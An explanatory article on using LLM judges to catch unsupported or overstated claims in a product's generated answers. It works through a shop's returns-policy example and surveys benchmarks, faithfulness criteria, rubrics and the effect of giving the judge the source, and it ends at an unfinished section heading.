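# Using LLM judges to catch unsupported detail in a product's generated text

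## What an LLM judge does in product quality assurance

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads another language model's text and returns a verdict or a score. Companies use judges for quality assurance in products that answer customers' questions, summarize documents or draft messages, because these products generate far more text than any staff could read. The model that writes the text users see is called the generator. In many products, the software gives the generator material such as a company policy, passages from a search or a call transcript along with the user's request. This material is called the source, and the generator's answer should be based on it.

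Generators sometimes add unsupported detail, which is a specific statement that nothing in the source supports, written in the same confident tone as the rest of the answer. The statement may be true, but it is still a fault because the user assumes it comes from the source. The industry usually calls this "hallucination", a broader term that also covers false statements a model makes from memory. An answer is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, and factually correct if every claim is true. A team has to decide which of the two it is checking.

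Teams run these checks at three points. During development, an engineer who has changed the generator's instructions runs the generator on a fixed set of test questions and has the judge read the answers, to catch a bad change early. Before a release, the team repeats this on a larger set, often comparing the new version with the current one, and uses the result to help decide whether to ship. On live traffic, the judge reads all or a sample of the answers to real customers, either before or after the customer sees them. In the first two cases, the team picks the questions, so it can write a reference answer for each, which is an answer it accepts as correct, and the judge can compare the generator's answer with it. Live questions have no reference answers, but the judge can still compare each answer with the source the generator used.

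### A returns policy and two answers

In an invented example, an online shop has a returns policy of four sentences: "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery. Items must be unused. We do not take back sale items. We usually issue refunds within 10 days." A customer who bought shoes three weeks ago asks whether the shop will take them back. Delivery cannot have come before the purchase, so the 30 days have not run out.

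According to Answer A, the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery if the shoes are unused and were not a sale item. Answer B includes all of this and adds that the shop issues refunds within 10 days, the money goes back to the customer's card, the box contains a return label, and the shop approves 95% of returns. A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check separately. Answer A contains three claims and Answer B contains seven.

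| Claim | In answer A | In answer B | In the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days of delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Items must be unused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No returns of sale items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds within 10 days | No | Yes | Only with "usually" |
| Refund goes to the customer's card | No | Yes | No |
| Return label is in the box | No | Yes | No |
| Shop approves 95% of returns | No | Yes | No |

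The policy supports everything in answer A. Of the four additions in answer B, the first has some basis in the policy, but the generator dropped one word and so turned a usual practice into a promise. The other three have no basis in the policy, though any of them could be true of this shop.

B looks like the better answer to someone who has not seen the policy. It covers what the customer will want to know next, including when the money arrives, where it goes and how to send the shoes back. A figure like 95% seems to come from a record, because people seldom give such an exact number without one. A reader who already knows about the 30-day limit will see that B states it correctly and may well trust the rest as a result. "Within 10 days" is also crisper than "usually within 10 days". A reader can see all these strengths in the answer itself, but has to compare it with the policy to find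 the fault.

Scoring schemes can have the same bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that HealthBench, a test of health advice, and open-ended chat benchmarks in general can reward longer responses, which have more chances to meet the positive criteria on the marking sheet. OpenAI therefore corrects for length, deducting 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the version of the test for clinicians. This lowers the score of GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 3,818 characters, from 57.2 to 51.8. A marking sheet for the returns assistant with a point for "tells the customer how the refund will arrive" would favor B in the same way, whether or not the shop pays refunds to cards. A length correction would help only a little here, because B is just a few sentences longer and the problem is what those sentences say.

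### What the judge receives and returns

The data platform company Databricks documents a judge, *RetrievalGroundedness*, that checks for unsupported detail in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and the generator answers from them. The judge's input is a trace, a log of the steps the application took to handle one request. The trace must contain the user's request, the final response and at least one retrieval step with the passages it returned. The judge model compares the response with those passages and returns "yes" if they support the response or "no" if the response contains hallucinations. It also returns a written rationale that sorts the statements into supported and unsupported and quotes the relevant passages.

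The judge needs no reference answer, and the test set in Databricks' demonstration contains only two questions, without answers. A developer can run the judge on a single trace or on a batch, and can replace the default judge model with another. The judge has a narrow job, and separate Databricks judges check whether the search step found enough material and whether that material was relevant.

Given the returns policy as the retrieved passage, a judge of this kind should return "yes" for answer A and "no" for answer B, and list B's four additions in the rationale. The "yes" or "no" alone carries little information, because answer B would get the same "no" if its only fault were the missing "usually", and so would an entirely invented answer. A team has to use the rationale to learn how bad an answer is or what to fix, so it matters whether the judge has found all four faults or only the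 most glaring one.

This is pointwise judging, in which the judge assesses one answer at a time. Google DeepMind (2024) built the FACTS Grounding benchmark from requests that each come with a document. Its judging is also pointwise but has two stages. A quality judge first throws out responses that fail to address the user's request, and a grounding judge then checks the rest against the document. Three different models served as judges, and the final score is averaged across the judges and 1,719 examples. The first stage is needed because a grounding check alone would give full marks to a returns assistant that answered every question with "Please contact the shop", since that answer contains no unsupported detail.

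In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This suits a team checking whether a new version of its generator beats the old one, and the team doesn't have to define a rating scale. But a judge that sees answers A and B without the policy, like the customer, has every reason to pick B. Pairwise judging also has known biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

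### Why generators add unsupported detail

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper from a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. It treats hallucinations as errors in binary classification, the sorting of statements into correct and incorrect ones. It argues that when a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure during pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text, leads it to produce some incorrect ones. Later training does not remove the habit, the paper argues, because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty and developers optimize their models to do well on tests.

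A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains, and guessing is better at any chance above zero. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below one half. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, which they expect to help more than adding further hallucination tests.

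Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the trade-off on factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. A test that counted only correct answers would show an improvement, but on Anthropic's net score Mythos 5.1 is slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error.

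Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns true and false statements, whereas the returns assistant has to distinguish what this shop's policy contains from what such policies tend to contain. A similar pressure still seems likely, even when the generator is given the source. The generator has learned from many shops' return pages. If many of those pages promise refunds to the original card and a label in the box, such promises are a natural way to continue an answer about returns. And if the people or models who grade answers in training don't have the policy and prefer B, they teach the generator to write more answers like B. This is an extrapolation, and experiments that isolate the effect would be useful. There is better evidence that the fault persists when the source is supplied. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at the software company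 Vectara and several universities, found that models given the right context still frequently introduce unsupported information or contradict the context.

### How often it happens

Published rates run from zero to about 30%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what is counted, such as answers or claims. In the returns example, one answer in two (50%) has a fault, but only four claims in ten (40%) do. The gap can be much wider for long answers. If 1% of claims are unsupported and faults occur independently, about 18% of answers with twenty claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

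Tests that set a single trap are at the low end. In *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked each model 204 questions about a metric that does not appear in the long document supplied. The score is the share of questions on which the model does not make up evidence for that metric. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is less directly comparable.

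Anthropic tests for something close to this, which it calls "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists them separately from factual hallucinations. Some of the prompts refer to missing context, such as an attachment that never arrived. According to a press report, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), Opus 4.7 handled 91.8% of these prompts correctly and Mythos Preview 93.8%. The same report mistakenly describes these figures as hallucination rates of around 90%, when the models failed on only about 8% and 6% of the prompts. Anthropic's later system card describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

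The highest figure comes from *HalluHard* (2026), a test closer to real professional work. It consists of 950 multi-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails the check or if the reference's content does not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with web search, had hallucination rates of about 30%. The rates rose in later turns as the models built on their own earlier errors. Both models are now at least a generation old, so current rates are probably lower, but the test shows that keeping every claim tied to a source over a long exchange is much harder than noticing that one number is missing.

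Newer models are not always more faithful to their sources. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which includes a later edition of Google's grounding test, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall factuality score, 68.8 against 62.1 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on grounding alone it scored lower than the older model, 69.0% against 74.2%, a gap larger than the error margins. If this edition also fails responses that do not address the request, as the original did, then not all of the 26% to 31% of responses that failed contained unsupported detail.

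Hallucination rates announced at product launches need the most careful reading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra to show that the model's stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% in the early afternoon to 2% by 5:20 p.m. The figure for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. The system card describes a separate test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that the results should not be read as production rates. The results also measure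 whether answers are true, not whether a source supports them, so a shop that wants to know how often its assistant goes beyond the returns policy will have to check the assistant's answers against that policy.

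## Deciding what counts as unsupported

Before a shop can check its assistant's answers against the returns policy, it has to decide what counts as a fault. It could penalize every claim the policy doesn't support, or only claims that conflict with the policy or are otherwise false. Both rules catch most bad answers, but only the first penalizes true claims that are missing from the policy.

### Two criteria

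*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the two rules as formulas. In these, a is an answer, c is a claim in it, and R is the text the judge compares the answer with. R ⊨ c means R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊭ c means it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means R contradicts c. An answer scores 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't.

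Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim c with R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise.

The factual correctness label is 1, marking an error, if the generated text contains at least one claim that the reference material contradicts, or one that can be verified and is not true. Otherwise the label is 0.

An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if any claim lacks support. It fails the factual-correctness criterion only if R contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable detail such as a date, name or number is false. The difference comes from the symbol ⊭, which covers both claims that a text contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. A true detail that the text doesn't mention therefore fails the faithfulness criterion but not the factual-correctness criterion.

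Four answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" show where this leads, if R is the one-word reference answer "Paris".

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Pass | Pass |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Fail | Fail |
| "Lyon" | Fail | Fail |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | Fail | Pass |

The two criteria give different results only for the answer about the Seine, which is correct but adds a true detail that the reference answer doesn't contain. An answer of "I am not sure" would pass under both, even if it is unhelpful, because it makes no factual claim.

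For the returns assistant, R is the four-sentence policy. Answer A passes under both criteria. Answer B fails on faithfulness because the policy supports none of its four additions. The policy doesn't contradict them either, so the factual-correctness verdict depends on what the shop does. If it always issues refunds within 10 days, pays them to the card, packs a label and approves 95% of returns, B passes. A single refund on day 12 would make the 10-day claim false, and B would fail.

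A judge can't tell from the policy whether the four additions in B are true. It can use what it learned in training to answer a question about Paris, but this shop's refund records were probably never in its training data. A judge told to flag only false details would have to guess, and it would probably let all four additions through because they are plausible.

### How much the criterion changes the verdicts

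Valjakka and colleagues' experiment concerns benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but whose judges may be applying the faithfulness criterion. The team drew 300 questions from three public collections: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. A human annotator labeled all of them for factual correctness, looking up details when the reference answer did not settle the matter, and found hallucinations in 38% to 51% of answers, depending on the model. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90%.

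Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Nearly half of the answers were hallucinations, so the two annotators would have agreed on about 50% by chance. They actually agreed on about 90%, which gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The exact figure is 0.81, a sensible upper limit on the agreement to expect from an LLM judge here.

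Seven models then judged the same answers with several prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The correctness prompt did not count extra correct details as hallucinations, and had the judge answer a short series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, as a range over the three models that wrote the answers.

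| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4 changed the most between prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers the human annotator passed and missed only 4 of the 401 the annotator failed. It flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, which is why its kappa there was close to zero. With the correctness prompt, its false alarms fell to 76 and its misses rose to 47.

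Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed. Even with the faithfulness prompt, it raised only 84 false alarms, so it seems to have passed most true elaborations although the prompt told it to flag any unsupported claim. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the reason. The model's high kappa is useful to a team measuring factual correctness but should worry one that wants strict faithfulness, because a judge that passes true additions to trivia answers may also pass additions to a returns policy that merely sound true.

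A prompt that works on simple examples can still fail on real answers. Llama-3-8B passed a check of six simple cases designed to show that a judge could follow the correctness prompt. With that prompt, however, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations and agreed with the human less than before on two of the three sets of answers.

The two prompts differ in layout as well as criterion, so the table alone can't show which made the difference. A control experiment with GPT-5-mini tested the two factors separately by writing each criterion both as a short definition and as a structured series of questions. Over all 900 answers, the faithfulness criterion gave a kappa of 0.41 in the short form and 0.31 in the structured one, while the correctness criterion gave 0.71 and 0.74. The choice of criterion therefore affected agreement much more than the layout did. A third main prompt, with extra rules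 for awkward cases, brought no consistent gain. A clear sentence about absent information will probably help a team writing its own judge prompt more than a page of procedure would.

Another test shows more directly that elaboration causes false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each down to its core by deleting words, without adding or changing any. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. For example, an answer naming *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel lost its sentences about the plot and the book's reputation. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. Elaboration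 therefore accounts for more than half of the false alarms, and something else must explain the rest.

### Which criterion suits which product

Valjakka and colleagues say explicitly that these are false alarms only if the goal is to measure factual correctness. Their references were short answers, often a single name, and a good reply would normally contain more. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved passages, and they leave a comparison with human faithfulness labels to later work. Their figures can't show how well GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 would apply the faithfulness criterion to a returns policy.

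*HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into eleven types, counts "baseless information" as a fault only where the task requires the output to keep strictly to the material supplied. A request for gift ideas or an explanation of photosynthesis calls for new information, so a rule against anything absent from the prompt would make no sense for either. The returns assistant should keep to its supplied material, because customers read its answers as the shop's own terms.

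For a product like this, the faithfulness criterion is the better default because a judge can apply it using only the policy, without guessing about refund records. The drawback is that staff will see flags on some claims that are true and useful. For example, customers would like to know if the shop packs a return label in every box, but the judge will flag that claim if the policy doesn't mention it. Staff can stop these flags by adding the fact to the policy. True claims that are flagged repeatedly are a fair guide to what the policy should cover.

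A team also has to match the criterion with the right comparison text. A reference answer for the shoe question might read "Yes, within 30 days of delivery, if they are unused and were not a sale item." A judge using that sentence for comparison would mark even a correctly worded "usually within 10 days" as absent, although the policy contains it. Checking strict faithfulness against a short reference answer reproduces the problem in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, so a team that wants faithfulness needs to give the judge the source.

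### Lost uncertainty

The missing "usually" in answer B is less obvious than an invented return label, because the rest of the statement is in the policy. Judges often miss it, even though the faithfulness formula covers this case, because the policy's "usually within 10 days" is not sufficient evidence for the answer's "within 10 days".

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies a fault in AI systems that store short memories of earlier conversations. In the opening example, someone tells an agent, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores a memory that Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026. The agent later reads the memory and gives Alice access she never had. The memory kept the claim but omitted that it was hearsay. Kwon calls this "factwashing" and treats it as separate from hallucination, since a metric based only on the claim would score the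 memory as correct.

Kwon's software compares each memory with the conversation it came from, mostly using lists of words that signal doubt, denial, a condition or a speaker. If the conversation contains "rumor has it" and the memory has nothing equivalent, the software flags the memory. Kwon compared these rules with two LLM judges on 44 real memories, 20 of which a human labeler had marked as misleading. Like the labeler, the judges had to decide whether the memory would mislead someone reading it later.

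The rules flagged 19 of the 20 misleading memories, a recall of 0.95. The LLM judges missed more of them, with a recall of 0.30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.50 for the larger Claude Sonnet 5. But the judges had higher precision, the share of flags that were right, at 1.00 for Haiku and 0.91 for Sonnet, compared with 0.73 for the rules. In their written reasons for the cases they missed, the judges noted that the memory had kept the "core fact" or the key information, so they seem to have checked whether the claim survived and paid little attention to how certain it was.

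The comparison is small and probably makes the rules look better than they are. Kwon was the only labeler, and reports the same precision and recall for the 109 memories used to tune the software, so the tuning may have given the rules an advantage. On a separate set of 46 examples, written with phrasings missing from the word lists, Haiku's recall was 0.92 and the rules' was 0.58. No word list can include every way people signal doubt. Kwon tried only one question and two models, and accepts that a better-worded prompt might do better.

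An obvious improvement is to ask the judge about certainty separately. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six such questions for judging summaries, including whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact. Kwon tried a narrower version, in which a model reads one sentence at a time, marks whether it expresses doubt or names a source, and quotes the words that show it. Compared with the word lists, this raised recall from 0.62 to 0.79 for doubt and from 0.45 to 0.60 for named sources, with similar precision. But when Kwon let the model add flags to real memories that the rules had passed, it added three, all wrong. A separate question about certainty still seems worth including, but a team should test it on its own answers before relying on it.

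How much lost qualifications matter depends on the material. In conversations that Kwon had filled with hearsay, 11 of the 20 bad memories had lost a hedge, a speaker or other qualification. In business email, only 2 of 29 had, and nearly all the others contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. The returns policy has only one hedge to lose, but summaries of medical notes have many more. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested tended to make statements more certain when rewording them. In one example, a small Qwen model turned a radiologist's tentative impression into a firm finding. When texts were reworded repeatedly, shifts in certainty accumulated in medical texts, while most of those in scientific texts came in the first rewrite. A product that summarizes a document and then answers questions from the summary should therefore compare its answers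 with the original document.

### One bad claim in a good answer

Under both formulas, a single bad claim fails the whole answer. People who label answers may not apply such a strict rule, even when they mean to. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*, using four collections of summaries in which each summary was labelled faithful or unfaithful. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence separately, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule and is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0.67.

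If the labels followed the strict rule and the judges were accurate enough, the labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. On two of the collections, they correlated better with the mean for all five judges. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on the HaluEval collection was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two, the mean did better for three of the five judges. One mistaken flag distorts the minimum much more than the mean, so Zhang and colleagues labeled 492 sentences by hand to check the judges' accuracy. They found that each judge's error rate was low enough for the comparison to be valid.

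In some summaries labeled "faithful", all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the faithful summaries in the four collections. A manual review of a sample confirmed that between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection. Labels on single sentences had the same problem. One sentence labeled faithful said that a city would provide a 10.4-acre parcel of land for housing, but the source only reported a recommendation to approve the terms. Another said that a resolution had passed with "unanimous" support, but the source recorded only that the ayes had it. In both cases, human labelers missed that the sentence had dropped the source's uncertainty.

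The evidence that people make such mistakes is stronger than the evidence that they average across a text to form an overall impression. The "faithful" summaries in HaluEval are news summaries that were assumed to be faithful, so they don't show how people judge. In the collection with the 40% figure, more than half of the hand-checked sentences were fragments or too unclear to label. Some of the labels come from annotators who marked individual errors, and the benchmark applied the strict rule afterwards. Those annotators must have overlooked the errors they left unmarked, since nobody asked them for an overall impression.

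Either way, a team should be careful about asking its labelers for one verdict on a whole answer. Suppose the assistant gives answer A and adds only that a return label is in the box. Three of its four claims have support, so a labeler going by overall impression may well pass it. A judge that correctly flags the claim about the return label would then appear to be wrong. Labelers should check each claim separately, and the team should then apply the strict rule to their verdicts in software or a spreadsheet.

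### A rubric for the returns assistant

Writing these decisions down in a rubric gives human labelers and the judge the same rules to work from. The shop's rubric could read as follows.

The judge should compare each claim in the answer with the returns policy and the customer's message, using no other knowledge of this shop or of shops in general. It should give each claim one label.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
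|---|---|---|
| Supported | The policy or the message states or implies the claim, in any wording | "You still have at least a week to return them." |
| Contradicted | The policy conflicts with the claim | "You have 60 days to return them." |
| Overstated | The policy makes a weaker claim, and the answer drops a hedge or a condition | "The shop issues refunds within 10 days." |
| Absent | The policy is silent, and the claim concerns the shop, its goods or the return | "A return label is in the box." |
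| Harmless | The claim is a courtesy or common knowledge, and the customer learns nothing about the shop's terms from it | "Sorry the shoes didn't work out." |

An answer fails if any claim in it contradicts the policy, overstates it or is absent from it. A claim that the policy does not contain is absent even if the judge knows it is true. A failed claim is severe if a customer who relies on it could lose money, miss a deadline, have a return refused or hold the shop to a promise it has not made. All other failed claims are minor.

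The "harmless" label needs tight limits, because almost any addition looks harmless to someone who thinks it is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which proposes a labeling scheme for summaries, separates the source document from outside knowledge of the world but treats knowledge of the language as part of every document. The same boundary is sensible for the shop. A labeler may use ordinary English and simple arithmetic to see that a customer who bought shoes three weeks ago has at least nine days left, but may not use the knowledge that most shops refund to the original card.

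The rubric still needs a rule for hedged guesses, such as "the refund probably goes to your card". Under the annotation rules of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, a wrong answer given with visible uncertainty is an error, and only an unsupported claim presented as fact is a "hallucination". If the shop followed this and left hedged guesses unflagged, a generator could avoid every flag by adding "probably" to invented details. A safer rule is to accept a guess only if the answer also makes clear to the customer that the policy doesn't cover the point.

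Severity could also depend on the type of detail. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, reserves its severe category for definite statements about a patient's existing condition or history. The statement must concern a time, a count, a measured value, a test result or a medication, and have no basis in anything the patient side said earlier. Rewordings and rough approximations are exempt. A rule like this is easy to apply consistently, since a labeler can recognize a number without imagining its consequences. But it would classify the shop's 95% approval rate as severe but not the 10-day promise, which has some basis in the policy.

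Under the shop's rubric, answer A passes and answer B fails with four flags. The 10-day promise is overstated, and it is severe because customers may hold the shop to it. The other three claims are absent. The refund to the card is severe because a customer who would not have accepted store credit may be counting on the money. The return label is severe because a customer without one may have to pay for postage. The approval rate is the most blatant invention of the four, but it is minor because it doesn't change what this customer has to do or will receive. A shop that regards such a figure as advertising should list it as severe in the rubric.

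## Choosing what the judge is shown

The shop's rubric requires the judge to compare each claim with the returns policy and the customer's message, so the software must give the judge both. Many checks leave out the source and give the judge only a question and an answer. This blind judge is easy to build, and its verdicts usually sound reasonable. An informed judge is the same model with the same instructions, but it also receives the source.

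*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares judging with and without the retrieved passages on seven public datasets. All three authors work for the company Hosho. In the paper's opening example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a story to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow it to determine the cost, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the price range. An assistant should decline to guess when it lacks information, so the answer looks right unless the judge can see that the passages contained the information.

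### Why a blind judge misses the conflict

Suppose two shops use the same assistant, and it tells a customer at each shop that a return label is in the box. Only the first shop's policy mentions the label, so the claim is unsupported at the second. A judge that isn't shown the policies receives identical text in both cases, so whichever verdict it gives will be wrong for one of the shops.

Kumar and colleagues state this as a condition on the judge's input. Let w be the source, y an answer, a(y, w) the correct verdict on that answer, and h(w) whatever part of the source reaches the judge. The input is adequate if

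h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

Two sources may look the same to the judge only if they call for the same verdicts. For a blind judge, h(w) is empty whatever the source is, so all policies look the same. A more capable model can't fix this, because the information isn't in its input. A team can still leave out some of the source, because checking an answer requires only the parts that bear on the answer's claims.

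A blind judge can still use what it learned in training, which is enough to reject "Lyon" as the capital of France. But the generator learned from similar text, so its inventions are likely to seem plausible to the judge. Training therefore helps the judge catch odd inventions more than ordinary-sounding ones like the return label.

The same knowledge can mislead a judge that does have the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models locate unsupported content, using more than 1,000 human-annotated examples. The models had difficulty with statements that were true but absent from the source, because these matched what the models had learned. They also tended to flag details that the text left out, even when told to check only the facts it contained. For example, a judge might wrongly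 fault Answer A for not mentioning refunds. A team can filter out many of these flags by requiring the judge to quote the words in the answer that it objects to.

### Prompts that look for suspicious details

Some teams have no source to give the judge, so they ask it to look for signs of invention instead. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, includes such a prompt for GPT-4.1. The judge reads a question and an answer and returns a probability that the answer contains hallucinations. The prompt lists five warning signs: "suspiciously specific details" such as invented names, dates and statistics; contradictions of widely known facts; false confidence about obscure topics; internal inconsistency; and plausible-sounding fabrication.

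In answer B, the 95% approval rate fits the first sign well, but so does the 30-day limit, which comes straight from the policy. The claim about the return label contains no name, date or number, so it would probably pass. Specific details are worth checking because they can do harm if wrong, but they aren't necessarily unsupported.

Pawar and colleagues report no accuracy for this blind judge, so their paper gives no evidence that the prompt works. Their results concern a different approach, which measures how uncertain the generator was. One method asks the generator the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the semantic entropy:

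SE = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. If the ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If they all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, so the method does not flag a problem.

Checking whether a generator's answers agree with each other misses a mistake that it makes every time. An assistant that makes an unsupported promise of a return label in all ten answers would get a perfect score for consistency. Among the questions that led to hallucinations, the share with all the answers in one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The grouping relies on overall similarity, so two long summaries that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same group.

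Prompts for informed judges can name the same fault and give the judge a way to check for it. A prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes the reference evidence and counts an answer as hallucinated if, among other things, it "adds specifics absent from the source". *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the judge a whole article and tells it to verify the answer using only that article. Its prompt exempts supplementary remarks that make no specific factual claim, much as the "harmless" label does in the shop's rubric.

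### How much the source helps

The blind judge in Kumar and colleagues' study is fairly strong because its instructions name the kinds of fault to look for. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labeled whether a document supports each claim. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

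Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The models' prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, but paying for the most expensive one made little difference without the document. Gemini wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that it caught about 58% of unsupported claims without the document and 74% with it, so it still missed about a quarter.

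The blind judge flagged too little in the house example, but blind judges often flag too much. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with errors marked by people, the three blind judges flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers, while the informed judges flagged 25–57%. Making the blind judge stricter about evidence within the answer did not help. When Kumar and colleagues added a check for statements that contradict each other, false alarms fell by about two thirds, but recall also fell, from 0.65 to 0.30. Most of these answers were internally consistent and conflicted only with the source.

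How much the source helps depends on the task. On summaries of long documents in another collection, HaluEval, showing the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text well. For translations from English into German and Russian, supplying the original sentence lowered recall by 7 to 11 points.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before most of their runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm the dates. The gap between blind and informed judges is among the results that held up, and the LLM-AggreFact figures are based directly on human labels. Some of the more detailed results below are less certain, because a small language model classified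 whether a judge's complaint matched an error a person had marked, and nobody checked those classifications by hand.

### The wrong document

A judge shown the wrong source can do worse than one shown no source. Kumar and colleagues replaced each RAGTruth source with the source for a different answer, matched by task and approximate length. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. There are many false alarms partly because a complaint counted if the judge made it in any of three runs.

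| What the judge saw | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.61 | 12.4 |
| Answer and wrong source | 0.76 | 20.9 |
| Answer and true source | 0.92 | 7.5 |

With the wrong source, recall rose because the judge flagged much more text, and some of that text happened to contain real errors. A team that measured only recall would mistakenly think the wrong document had made the judge more accurate.

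In a product, the wrong document might be last year's returns policy or the policy for another country. The judge would then report supported claims as absent or contradicted, and staff might spend days adjusting the generator before anyone checked the judge's input. Unrelated documents did much less damage when the judge was also shown the correct source. Adding two, five or ten of them reduced recall from 0.92 to 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87 respectively.

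### Adding a reference answer

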